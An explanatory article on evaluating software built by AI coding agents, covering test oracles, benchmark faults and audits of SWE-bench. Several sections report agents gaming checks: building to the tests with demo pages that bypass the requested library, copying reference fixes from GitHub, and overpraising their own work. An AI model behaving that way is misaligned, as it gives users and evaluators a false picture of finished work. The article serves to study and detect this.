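# How to evaluate software built by AI coding agents: finding defects, assigning errors and generalising from cases

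## What a study of agent-built software measures

A coding agent is a computer program that writes other programs. It combines a large language model, which produces text and code, with a scaffold. The scaffold is ordinary software that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code, and returns the results so the model can continue. A person describes the software they want, and the agent writes it and tries it out. The result can be anything from a one-line fix to a whole application.

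Some researchers study agent-built software to learn how well agents work, so that a company can decide which one to use and how closely to check its output. Others study it to learn how agents behave, for instance whether an agent that reports a finished job has finished it. Both purposes require comparing the software with what somebody asked for. In practice, other software makes this comparison, and it can make errors too.

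### One run, from request to score

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), an experiment by Microsoft researchers, illustrates the parts of an evaluation. The researchers gave a coding agent a working data table, a grid on a web page whose rows a visitor can sort and select. The table used React, a toolkit for building web pages, and the agent had to rebuild it with Angular, a different toolkit, as a library that other programmers could reuse. The original table served as the specification, so all of its behaviour counted as correct, including its bugs.

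The agent was GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line tool for developers, with Claude Opus 4.7 as its model. It worked in a container (a self-contained software environment that starts the same every time) with the usual developer's tools and internet access, and it could run commands without anyone's approval. In this run, it had no access to the tests later used to grade its work. Its instructions were to check its work against the original and stop when it believed the job was complete. It built a library and wrote eleven files of its own tests for small pieces of the code. It also raised the idea of a fuller test in a browser but dropped it, saying that "the unit tests cover the logic".

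The researchers then used their evaluation harness, the software that sets up a task, runs the agent, collects what it delivers and calls the grader. Here they had to add a small demonstration page, because a library displays nothing until a page uses it. The grader was a set of 222 hidden tests, whose source the agent cannot read. Each test drove a browser as a visitor would and checked one behaviour against the original table. The original passes all 222 tests in the same harness, so it also serves as a reference solution, showing that a full score is possible. The agent's library passed 189 of the 222, which is its recorded score.

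Terms vary from paper to paper, and "harness" causes most of the confusion. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "agent harness" for the scaffold and "evaluation harness" for the software that runs the evaluation. A bug in the scaffold is a defect in the product, because evaluating an agent means evaluating its model and scaffold together, while a bug in the evaluation harness is the researcher's error. The guide also separates the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, commands and edits, from the outcome, which is the state of things at the end. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

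An agent's closing message cannot replace a grader. Engineers at Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Most coding studies use tests or other fixed code as the grader, which is cheap and gives repeatable verdicts but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A second language model is better at grading varied answers, but its verdicts vary and somebody has to check them against human ones. Human graders are slower and cost more, but their judgments remain the standard for checking the other two.

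### Faults, failures and missing features

The library failed 33 tests, but its code may contain more or fewer than 33 mistakes, because one mistake can make a dozen tests fail and the tests may not reach every mistake.

Suppose someone asks an agent for a program that prints the number of days in a given month of a given year. The agent's program treats every fourth year as a leap year. That is a fault, because 1900 and 2100 are divisible by four but are not leap years. If a user enters February 2100, the program prints 29 instead of 28, which is a failure. The rule gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so people could use the program for decades without seeing a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls such a fault dormant until some input activates it.

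Now suppose the agent never wrote the code that reads month names. No line of the existing code is wrong, so a reviewer who reads it for mistakes can easily overlook the missing feature, and so can a tester who types only numbers. To find it, somebody has to go through the request item by item and look for the code that implements each one.

The word "defect" covers both cases. A classification standard from IEEE (2010), the engineers' professional body, defines a defect as any point where a product does not meet its requirements and needs repair or replacement, and sorts defects into "wrong", "missing" and "extra". It uses "fault" only for a defect that appears when the software runs, which is narrower than the usage of Avižienis and colleagues. IEEE made the standard inactive in 2020, but its three categories are still useful for evaluating agents, which can leave things out and add things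 nobody wanted.

All this takes the request as given. Avižienis and colleagues point out that software can comply with its specification and still fail its users, because the specification omitted something or described it badly, and that people may then disagree about whether it failed. Ma and colleagues avoided this dispute by defining the original table as correct. Researchers who start from a written request have to decide in advance whose interpretation of it counts.

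### The oracle problem

A tester who enters February 2023 into the calendar program has to know that the answer is 28. The source of that knowledge is called the oracle, and a lot of software has no good one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys what testers use instead. A few projects have a formal specification that a machine can check. Others derive the expected answer from another source, such as an earlier version or a program that a different team wrote for the same job. Testers can recognise some failures without a specification, since a crash is almost always wrong. Where none of these methods is enough, a person has to look at the output and decide whether it is correct.

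The survey also defines the problem formally. It compares *D*, the oracle at hand, which accepts or rejects an observed piece of behaviour *a*, with *G*, the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is correct (*D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*), and complete if it accepts everything correct (*G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*). In general an oracle cannot be both, and except in trivial cases nobody can consult *G* to find out how far *D* falls short.

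Even when the right answer to every test is known, tests usually cover only a sample of the possible inputs. SWEBOK, a guide to established knowledge in software engineering, defines testing as checking a program on a finite set of cases chosen from a usually infinite number. But when the possible inputs are finite, trying them all proves a program correct, as Hillel Wayne notes in his essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. With months as numbers and years from 1 to 9999, the calendar program has 119,988 possible inputs. A computer could run through them in moments, though checking the results would require a right answer for each one.

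Few programs can be tested on every possible input. A program that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. The data table has no limit on its possible inputs, because a visitor can sort, select and resize in sequences of any length. Dijkstra (1970) concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none.

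Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, make the same point in terms of sets. A test suite is a finite list of inputs, each paired with a judgement of the output. The set of programs that pass every test is far larger than the set of programs that satisfy the specification, and passing only places a program in the larger set. Passing is still evidence of correctness because it rules out every defect that the tests would have exposed, and the evidence is stronger when the tests would expose more of the likely defects. A suite of 222 well-chosen tests may therefore rule out many more defects than 222 variations on one click.

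### False passes and false fails

A grader can therefore be wrong in two ways. Suppose the grader in the calendar example tests February in 2000, 2023 and 2024, always giving the month as a number.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | Correct pass: the program applies the full leap-year rule and prints "28" for 2023. | False fail: the program prints "28 days". The request set no format, but the test accepts only "28". |
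| **Program is defective** | False pass: the program treats every fourth year as a leap year, or cannot read month names. No test touches either. | Correct fail: the program gives every February 28 days, and the test for 2024 exposes it. |

A false fail comes from a fault in the study: a wrong test, a badly worded task, or an evaluation harness that crashed before grading a good program. A false pass can occur without any such fault, because even a test suite whose expected answers are all correct can miss defects in behaviour that no test covers.

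Real false fails can be as trivial as the one in the table. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing published research results. Among other problems, the grader penalised the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. In a pilot by Sion and April, an agent passed the hidden tests on 19 of 20 small tasks and failed the other because its tests required behaviour that the specification didn't define.

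A grader can get the total number of passes nearly right while misjudging individual programs. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, of which 60 are correct. The grader wrongly rejects 6 of those and wrongly accepts 8 of the 40 defective ones. It reports 62 passes, close to the true 60, but 14 of its verdicts are wrong. That may be tolerable for someone who wants only the overall pass rate, but if someone picks one accepted program to study or use, the chance that it is defective is about one in eight (8 in 62).

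### Four levels of claim

The score of 189 is a fact about one library. It needs little more support as a claim about that library, because anyone can rerun the tests or read the code, regardless of how the library was made.

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about the agent as sold, but its results vary by chance from run to run. The same version of Copilot CLI, with the same model and instructions, produced libraries that scored 177, 165 and 189 in three separate runs, so a single run would have given a misleadingly exact figure. Results also depend on the task, since an agent that struggles with web tables may do well on something else. Ma and colleagues aim to evaluate the agent as sold, so they left the scaffold as the company ships it rather than use a standardised laboratory version that no customer runs.

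That choice makes it hard to claim anything about the model alone. Copilot CLI gives different models different default instructions and tools. When the study's GPT-5.5 runs score lower than its Claude runs under the same condition, the cause may be the model or the scaffold, so Ma and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the gap. The CORE-Bench episode shows how much a score can change while the model stays the same, but the grader and the scaffold both changed, so nobody can separate their effects. A claim about a model needs runs that vary the model in a fixed scaffold, or runs of the same model in several scaffolds.

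The widest claims, those about coding agents in general, need evidence from a range of products, models and kinds of software. The subtitle of *Building to the Test*, "coding agents deliver what you check, not what you requested", is a claim about all coding agents, but the paper's evidence comes from two models in one product on one task. The paper itself calls it an open question how common the behaviour is elsewhere. Titles often claim more than the papers under them, so readers should check how widely each statement in a study is meant to apply.

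### Case studies, benchmarks and the order of work

A case study uses several kinds of evidence to examine one project or a few. For a large piece of agent-built software, such as the C compiler that a group of Claude agents wrote, a researcher can run the program, read its code, follow the trajectory and trace a failure back to the decision that caused it. This can show that something happens, and often how it happens, but one project isn't enough to show how frequently it happens.

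A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks graded by the same procedure. SWE-bench, which asks agents to repair reported problems in real Python projects, is the best-known example for code. With hundreds of tasks, a researcher can estimate a success rate and compare agents. But few people examine any one result closely, so a poor test can keep giving every agent the same wrong result. Ma and colleagues say that benchmarks give up fidelity to gain scale, and that their own study does the reverse.

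The work goes in much the same order for either design. The researcher chooses the tests, checks that they accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones, and makes sure that the software under test is what somebody asked for. The researcher then looks for defects that the tests miss, first with random inputs, then with reviewers, code scanners and the project's history of repairs, and estimates how much all of these miss. The next step is to find the cause of each failure, which may lie in the evaluation harness. Repeated runs then show how much of the result is due to chance. After that, the researcher can judge how far a finding generalises beyond the one program, and whether to use another case or a benchmark to answer the next question.

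## Choose the tests and check that they are right

### Where the tests come from

Researchers get grading tests in three main ways. They take them from a project's history, write them for the task, or generate them from a program that already does the job.

SWE-bench and the benchmarks modelled on it take their tasks and tests from project history. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, somebody reports a problem (an "issue"), and a programmer later submits a change that fixes it, usually with new tests. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and the benchmark runs the programmer's tests on the agent's code changes (its "patch"). Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass after the fix, so they show whether the patch solved the problem. Others pass both before and after the fix, so a patch that fails them has broken something else.

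Tests from a project's history take little work to collect, and the problems they cover are real. But the programmer wrote them to confirm one particular fix, often after a long discussion that isn't given to the agent. The fixes are also public, so a model may have been trained on them.

Authors who write their own tasks can fit the tests to the instructions and keep both secret. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark that experts wrote from scratch, 76 of the 100 tasks are private. An author still knows the task too well to notice everything the instructions leave out. *TestJack* (2026), a study of coding benchmarks, found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, although DeepSWE's authors had written and reviewed those prompts themselves. (The prompt is the written task that the agent receives.)

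Generating tests from a reference program solves the oracle problem with little effort, because running the program supplies every expected answer. Ma and colleagues used the original data table this way. ProgramBench gives an agent some documentation and lets it run a program without seeing the code, then asks it to rebuild the program. Generated tests may turn every accident of the reference program into a requirement, including behaviour that no documentation mentions and that an agent has no reason to try. The essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that the benchmark is impossible.

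### Three checks before any agent runs

A researcher can check tests from any source before spending money on agents. The first step is to run the tests on the reference solution, which has to pass. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which used two well-known sets of short Python exercises, dropped two exercises at the start because their reference solutions failed the hidden tests.

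The researcher then grades the untouched code. It has to fail, because otherwise an agent would get credit for doing nothing. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a widely used benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and report that all 642 remaining tasks meet both conditions.

Finally, the same submission should get the same verdict every time, but tests that depend on timing or a network connection can give different results from one run to the next. Dan and colleagues discarded 16 tasks in which the list of required tests named a whole file, so one unreliable and unrelated test in that file could fail a correct patch. Grading the reference solution once might not reveal an unreliable test, so it makes sense to grade it several times.

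A task can meet all three conditions and still be unfair. Suppose the tests call a function by a name that appears only in the reference solution. The reference solution passes, the original code fails, and the results are the same on every run, but most correct patches would fail because they wouldn't use that name.

These checks also reveal little about how much the tests cover. A stricter version of the second check is to remove one part of the reference solution and see whether any test fails. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of several benchmarks' graders, did this with DeepSWE by deleting one block of changed lines at a time, and in 36 of 106 tasks an incomplete solution got full marks. The deleted lines have to affect the program's behaviour, because the tests should still pass if only a comment is missing.

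### Four faults in tests and prompts

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sorts the faults in benchmark tasks into four types: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts.

Overly strict tests require a detail of the original fix that isn't in the prompt. One SWE-bench task involves pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program. The task is to add type information to the diagrams. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, so they crash on loading if an agent solves the problem with a differently named function. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a second case, from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task is to stop a date field from crashing when somebody submits an enormous year, but the test accepts only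 a fix that returns the text "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does with other invalid dates, fails.

An underspecified prompt leaves out behaviour that the tests require and that the agent could not reasonably infer. For example, one task from the mathematics library SymPy is based on a change that fixed three separate issues with one function. The prompt describes only one of these issues, but the tests check all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

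The first two types overlap, and auditors sometimes disagree about which one applies. *Relic* (2026) offers a rule that covers both: test instances may be hidden, but requirements may not. If the prompt asks for a program that reads all valid JSON files (a common data format), an unfamiliar JSON file is a fair hidden test, but a file in another format is not.

Low-coverage tests leave part of the request unchecked. In a task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, the agent has to build a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests check only what happens when something goes wrong. Dan and colleagues point out that a cache would pass even if its read function always reported failure and its write function did nothing.

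A misleading prompt contradicts the tests or misdirects the agent. For example, one prompt from the webclients project says that a function takes an Element object, but the test passes it a Document object. An agent may fail this test because it followed the instructions.

Low coverage leads to false passes. The other three faults mostly lead to false fails, although an agent can sometimes pass by guessing what the tests require.

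### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried to remove such tasks. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then reported scores on it for almost every new model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

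For this audit, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the problems (59.4%). Roughly 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for functionality that the prompt didn't mention, and 7 had other faults.

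The 59.4% describes only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those problems because they were hard to pass, and tests that reject correct work make a problem harder to pass. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and did not examine the other 362. Tests that reject most correct solutions are probably rarer among those, since o3 regularly passed them, but the audit doesn't rule out low-coverage tests there.

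The faults also change what a high score means. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks on merit, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. Yet GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, required a new parameter named `edit_only` that the prompt did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning referred to Django having added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

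### Contamination

That is an example of contamination, meaning that a benchmark's problems or solutions were in a model's training data. To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Another model judged how much task-specific detail the answers revealed. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Google's model produced the corrected line of code when given only a task's ID number.

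*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested for leakage by questioning models about SWE-bench Verified before they could see the code. Human experts compared the answers with the hidden material. For every model tested, more than 65% of tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and for more than 18% the model could recall actual content from the patch or the tests. Such recall is more worrying, because a model that only knows which file to change still has to work out the change.

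Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. A model that hasn't seen the fix can still solve a task if the prompt gives enough information, but if the tests require a name that can't be guessed from the prompt, remembering the fix may be the only way to pass. The benchmark then favours whichever model saw more of the answers in training. OpenAI found some evidence of this, stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

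### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro also takes its tasks from project history, but many are larger. It adds written requirements and lists of the functions that the tests call, to try to close the gap between prompts and tests. It has 731 public tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark lasted five months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the public tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

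An automated filter checked the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of those 286, AI agents investigated each task several times with access to its code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process labelled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, forming their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the 731. OpenAI combined the results and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

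Unlike the 59.4%, these are shares of the whole benchmark. They may be too low, because the 445 tasks that the filter did not select got no detailed review. The reviewers also disagreed about the kinds of fault. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. We would expect this difference if false passes are harder to notice than wrongly rejected patches, which leave an error message to investigate.

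### What an 80.3% pass rate implies

The best model score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70%, so the top model must also have passed some broken ones.

Let *p* be the overall pass rate, *f* the share of broken tasks, *s* the pass rate on sound tasks and *b* the pass rate on broken ones. Then *p* = *s*(1 − *f*) + *bf*, which rearranges to

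*b* = (*p* − *s*(1 − *f*)) / *f*.

The model's pass rate on broken tasks, *b*, is lowest if it passed every sound task, so that *s* = 1. With an overall pass rate *p* of 0.803 and a broken share *f* of 0.3, *b* is then 0.103 / 0.3, or 34%. The model passed about 587 tasks and only about 512 were sound, so at least 75 passes came from the 219 broken ones. If the model passed only 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed more than half of the broken ones.

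| Share of tasks that are broken | Broken tasks passed, if the model passed every sound task | Broken tasks passed, if it passed 90% of sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (agents and researcher) | 28% | 55% |
| 30% (OpenAI's estimate) | 34% | 58% |
| 34.1% (engineers) | 42% | 62% |

The broken tasks include some with low-coverage tests, which are easy to pass, but these can explain only some of the broken tasks that the model passed. By the engineers' figures, the model passed broken tasks making up at least 14.4% of the benchmark, while tasks with low coverage as their main fault made up only 9.4%. The model therefore passed at least 5% of the benchmark, or about 37 tasks, despite some other main fault. By the agents' figures, the minimum is about 26 tasks.

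A model might pass those tasks by guessing well. Language models learn from the same kind of code that open-source programmers write, so they may choose the same name or error message without having seen the fix. In that case, the task's unfairness does little harm in practice. The model may also have memorised the fix. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though less than in Verified, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

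An agent with internet access can also look the answer up. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

The auditors may also have mistaken some difficult tasks for broken ones. The pass rate alone can't show which explanation is right, but it does show that a good part of the score comes from tasks where passing is weak evidence of skill.

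### Measuring the gap between prompt and tests

Tests commonly rely on names that the problem statement doesn't give. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which collects tasks from project histories in many programming languages, reports that tests often expect implementation details missing from the problem statement. It suggests adding hints about names to the prompt.

But the agent can also be at fault for a missing name. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages, and 18.1% of the failed stages failed because the hidden tests would not compile against the agent's code. Of the missing names, 44.1% were in the current stage's specification and another 30.5% were in an earlier one, so the agent had been given about three quarters of the names and hadn't used them. A researcher who sees an import error therefore has to search everything the agent received for the name before calling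 the test unfair.

Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure the gap across whole benchmarks. For each task, they asked two language models from different companies whether correct fixes by competent developers would all pass the tests, if those developers knew the project and had read the prompt but had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. They counted a task as overspecified only if both answers were no.

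The pair agreed on 100 of 112 tasks that earlier human audits had found overspecified, and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 tasks that looked sound. They then flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The 117 is higher than the 82 that OpenAI found, which makes sense because Aggarwal and Hu looked at all 500 tasks. The 30 best agents on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

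A low pass rate could mean that the flagged tasks are hard. So Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen only the unstated requirements in the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Loosening any test will let more patches through, and when they made the same model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. The difference supports the flags, but some of the 61% are probably wrong patches that the weaker tests let through. For instance, one loosened pylint test would accept a file path that the issue gives no reason to use.

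A broader study gives a lower figure for coding. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in nine fields. They reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and in 14.1% of the 5,041 coding tasks. The study defines a major fault as one that makes a task unsolvable, which is a stricter standard than a test that rejects some correct solutions.

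Experts who checked 56 of the automated auditor's major findings fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The auditor also missed about a third of the faults that the maintainers of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had independently found and repaired. It found fewer major faults when it had no access to records of agents' runs. Its percentages are therefore estimates, and a researcher who uses such a tool should confirm each finding before dropping a task.

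Auditors can confirm a finding by running code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit in which a model that flags a test as possibly too strict has to write a patch that follows the prompt and differs from the reference solution only in the detail that the test may be wrong to require. If the tests reject the patch, the auditors have an example that others can examine. The auditors still have to decide whether the patch is a reasonable reading of the prompt.

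### Repairing a task without giving away the answer

After confirming a fault, a researcher can loosen the test, add the missing requirement to the prompt, or drop the task. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, they left the hidden tests almost entirely unchanged. They added anything that the tests checked but the prompt left out, and usually dropped the task if the problem was in the tests. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because about half of the 480 needed changes only to the grading setup or the environment.

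One repaired task, from the security scanner vuls, was to list the applications installed on a Mac. When the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the tests required "Sample" for Sample.app, but the prompt didn't include an instruction to remove the ending. No agent had solved the task. After Dan and colleagues added that instruction, all five systems they tested did.

A prompt can also give too much detail. Some of the original prompts described the reference solution file by file, and one named the exact block of code to edit. Following such directions shows little about whether an agent can find a solution itself. Dan and colleagues required prompts to state the behaviour that the tests check, but not how the original fix achieved it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the revised prompt alone. The revision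 went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the tests. This check is slow, but it directly tests whether the prompt gives enough information.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses a method that needs fewer resources, in which three AI models from different families must all rate the prompt as sufficient. The paper acknowledges that the reviewers had seen the hidden tests, so they may have rated a requirement as obvious because the tests had revealed it.

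### Wrong patches that pass

Most of these audits started from failures, but Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, reviewed the successful patches of an early agent that used GPT-4. They judged more than half of those on SWE-bench Verified suspicious, either because the tests were too weak or because the issue or its discussion gave away the solution. Without the suspicious patches, the agent's score fell from 22.4% to 10.0%.

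In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used differential testing, which compares how two programs behave on the same input. A language model wrote additional tests, and the researchers ran them on the reference solution and on patches that had passed the official tests. If the results differed, two people with testing experience reviewed the case. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a charting library, handle missing data. The official test covered only points missing both coordinates. An agent's patch passed it but stopped with an error when a point was missing only one.

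Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that had counted as successes on two versions of SWE-bench. Some of these patches were miscounted because the software that read the test results had missed a failure. Correcting the verdicts changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also identified a simpler cause. SWE-bench ran only the test files that the original programmer had changed, so a patch could break a test elsewhere and still pass. They built PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which an agent's patch and the reference solution behave differently, and concluded that SWE-bench significantly overestimates agents' performance.

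A difference from the reference solution is a reason to investigate a patch, but it does not prove that the patch is wrong, because the prompt may allow both behaviours. *TestJack* treats the difference as a fault in the prompt when it comes from a requirement that the prompt does not state and that most models with passing runs skip. Adding a test for that requirement to remove false passes would create new false fails.

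### Auditing passes as well as failures

Suppose an agent passes 400 of a benchmark's 500 tasks. A researcher examines 50 of the 100 failures and finds that the grader was wrong about 20 of them. That suggests 40 of the 100 should have passed, so the researcher reports a corrected score of 440, or 88%. But if the researcher had also examined 50 of the passes and found 5 wrong patches, that would suggest 40 of the 400 should have failed, and the best estimate would again be 400, or 80%. The 10% error rate among the passes cancels the 40% error rate among the failures because there are four times as many passes.

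Auditing failures can only raise a score and auditing passes can only lower it, and published figures suggest that both corrections are large. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as correct, each of the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu also cite SWE-ABS, a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the top 30 agents' patches that had previously passed. At that rate, an agent that solves three quarters of the tasks would lose about 75 of them. The two studies used different methods, so their results can't simply be added together, but reading only one would give the wrong idea of which way the scores are biased.

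The sample should also include tasks that every agent passes. A test that accepts almost anything produces no failures and no disagreement between agents, so the results won't draw attention to it. Randomly sampling passes and failures separately gives a task with such a test a chance of being examined. The reviewer should read the patch and the prompt before seeing the grader's verdict, since it's easier to justify a verdict than to reach one independently.

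Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should include a record of how people checked the tasks, what they removed and which unstated details the tests require. OpenAI published the overall results of its two audits but not its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate a model's score, or check which of the broken tasks the model passed.

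## Check that the software tested is the software requested

Even tests with none of these faults check only the code they run, which may not be the code somebody asked for. Suppose the person in the calendar example wanted a function that other programmers could call from their own programs. The agent instead builds a web page that calculates and displays the number of days in a month, and leaves the function empty. The page works, so tests that read it all pass, even though the requested function does not work.

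Ma and colleagues saw agents do much the same with the data table, whose tests run on a demo page. The researchers wrote that page for the runs described so far. In other runs, the agents could use the tests while they worked, and all but one built their own demo page.

### Eighteen runs of one task

Copilot CLI attempted the task with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, three times each under three conditions. The same task description was used throughout, and it specified "standalone, reusable building blocks" rather than one big demo.

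In the first condition, the agents had no access to the 222 tests. In the second, they could run the tests as often as they liked but saw only each test's name (for example, "checkbox appears on row hover") and whether it passed. They were told to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the agents did not get that warning and were told to stop when the tests passed and they had covered what the task required.

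| Model | Access to the tests | Scores out of 222 | Runs with a tested feature missing from the library, or present but unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the warning | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
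| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries with gaps. With access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. But in 7 of those 11, the demo contained its own code for at least one feature, such as sorting, and the library's version was unused or absent. One GPT-5.5 run scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

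The score does not show whether a demo uses its library. Two Claude runs in the third condition both scored 222, although one demo relied on the library for all four features that the researchers checked and the other bypassed it for three of them. All six Claude runs with test access, including those that kept their libraries in use, left out their own tests and the package file that lets other programmers install the library. The three Claude runs without access each included that file and 10 or 11 files of their own tests.

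### Disable the library and rerun the tests

The researchers checked four features: selecting rows, sorting them, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. Each has to keep track of something, such as which rows a visitor has selected. In each of the 12 runs with test access, the researchers looked for library code that did this tracking and counted the places where the demo called it. Of the 48 features checked, the library had no such code for 8, and the demo never called the code for another 12. A script repeats the count, treating any mention of a library name as a use, so its mistakes should mostly favour the agent.

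Inspecting code by hand or with a script can lead to the wrong verdict, so Ma and colleagues also tested their verdicts. They replaced the body of a library function with code that does nothing and reran the tests for that feature. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo had its own resizing code. The same change to the library in a Claude run that had received the same score, 222, made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

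Disabling any of the 12 unused features changed no test results. As controls, the researchers also disabled three features that demos did use, and tests failed each time. Tests can still pass after a function is disabled, either because the demo doesn't use it or because the tests don't check what it does. The control in the Claude run shows that the tests do check resizing. Selection and sorting had no such control, so the conclusion that the demo doesn't use those features also depends on the reading of the code. A researcher could test this for sorting by disabling the demo's own sorting code as well. If the sorting tests then fail, they do check sorting, and they are checking the demo's own code.

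The audit doesn't show whether the 12 unused features work. The researchers graded those runs through the agents' own demos, which bypassed the library code for these features, so the tests never reached it. A score of 222 is therefore no evidence that the code works. Testing it would require a new demo that calls it.

A fair demo is hard to write. Ma and colleagues wrote one for each of the six runs without test access, and an early version of one supplied keyboard navigation that the agent's library lacked. When they removed the navigation from the demo, that run's score fell from 170 to 148.

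### The run that never used the tests

One GPT-5.5 agent in the second condition opened the test tool's help text once but never ran the tests. It finished in about nine minutes and built a library but no demo. The researchers later wrote a demo for it, and it scored 161, typical of the runs without access. The Claude agents with access took between 65 and 221 minutes and ran the tests between 35 and 114 times. Ma and colleagues conclude that access to the tests leads to trouble only when an agent uses them.

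One run is weak evidence for that conclusion. An agent that builds no demo can't put the features in one, which partly explains the clean results in this run and in the runs without access. The agents with access also received demo pages for the original table, which may have encouraged them to think in terms of pages.

The missing code is better evidence because it doesn't depend on who wrote the demo. All six libraries from the runs without access had their own code for selection, sorting and resizing, while three of the runs with access had no library code for at least one of these. The effect of the warning is less clear. The fault appeared in two of six runs with the warning and five of six without it, but the third condition changed several instructions at once, and Ma and colleagues draw no conclusion from the comparison.

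### Integrity or competence?

Ma and colleagues suggest that the fault may be a failure of either integrity or competence. The agent may know that the demo is only a way to test the library and satisfy the tests anyway, or it may not see the difference between the demo and the library.

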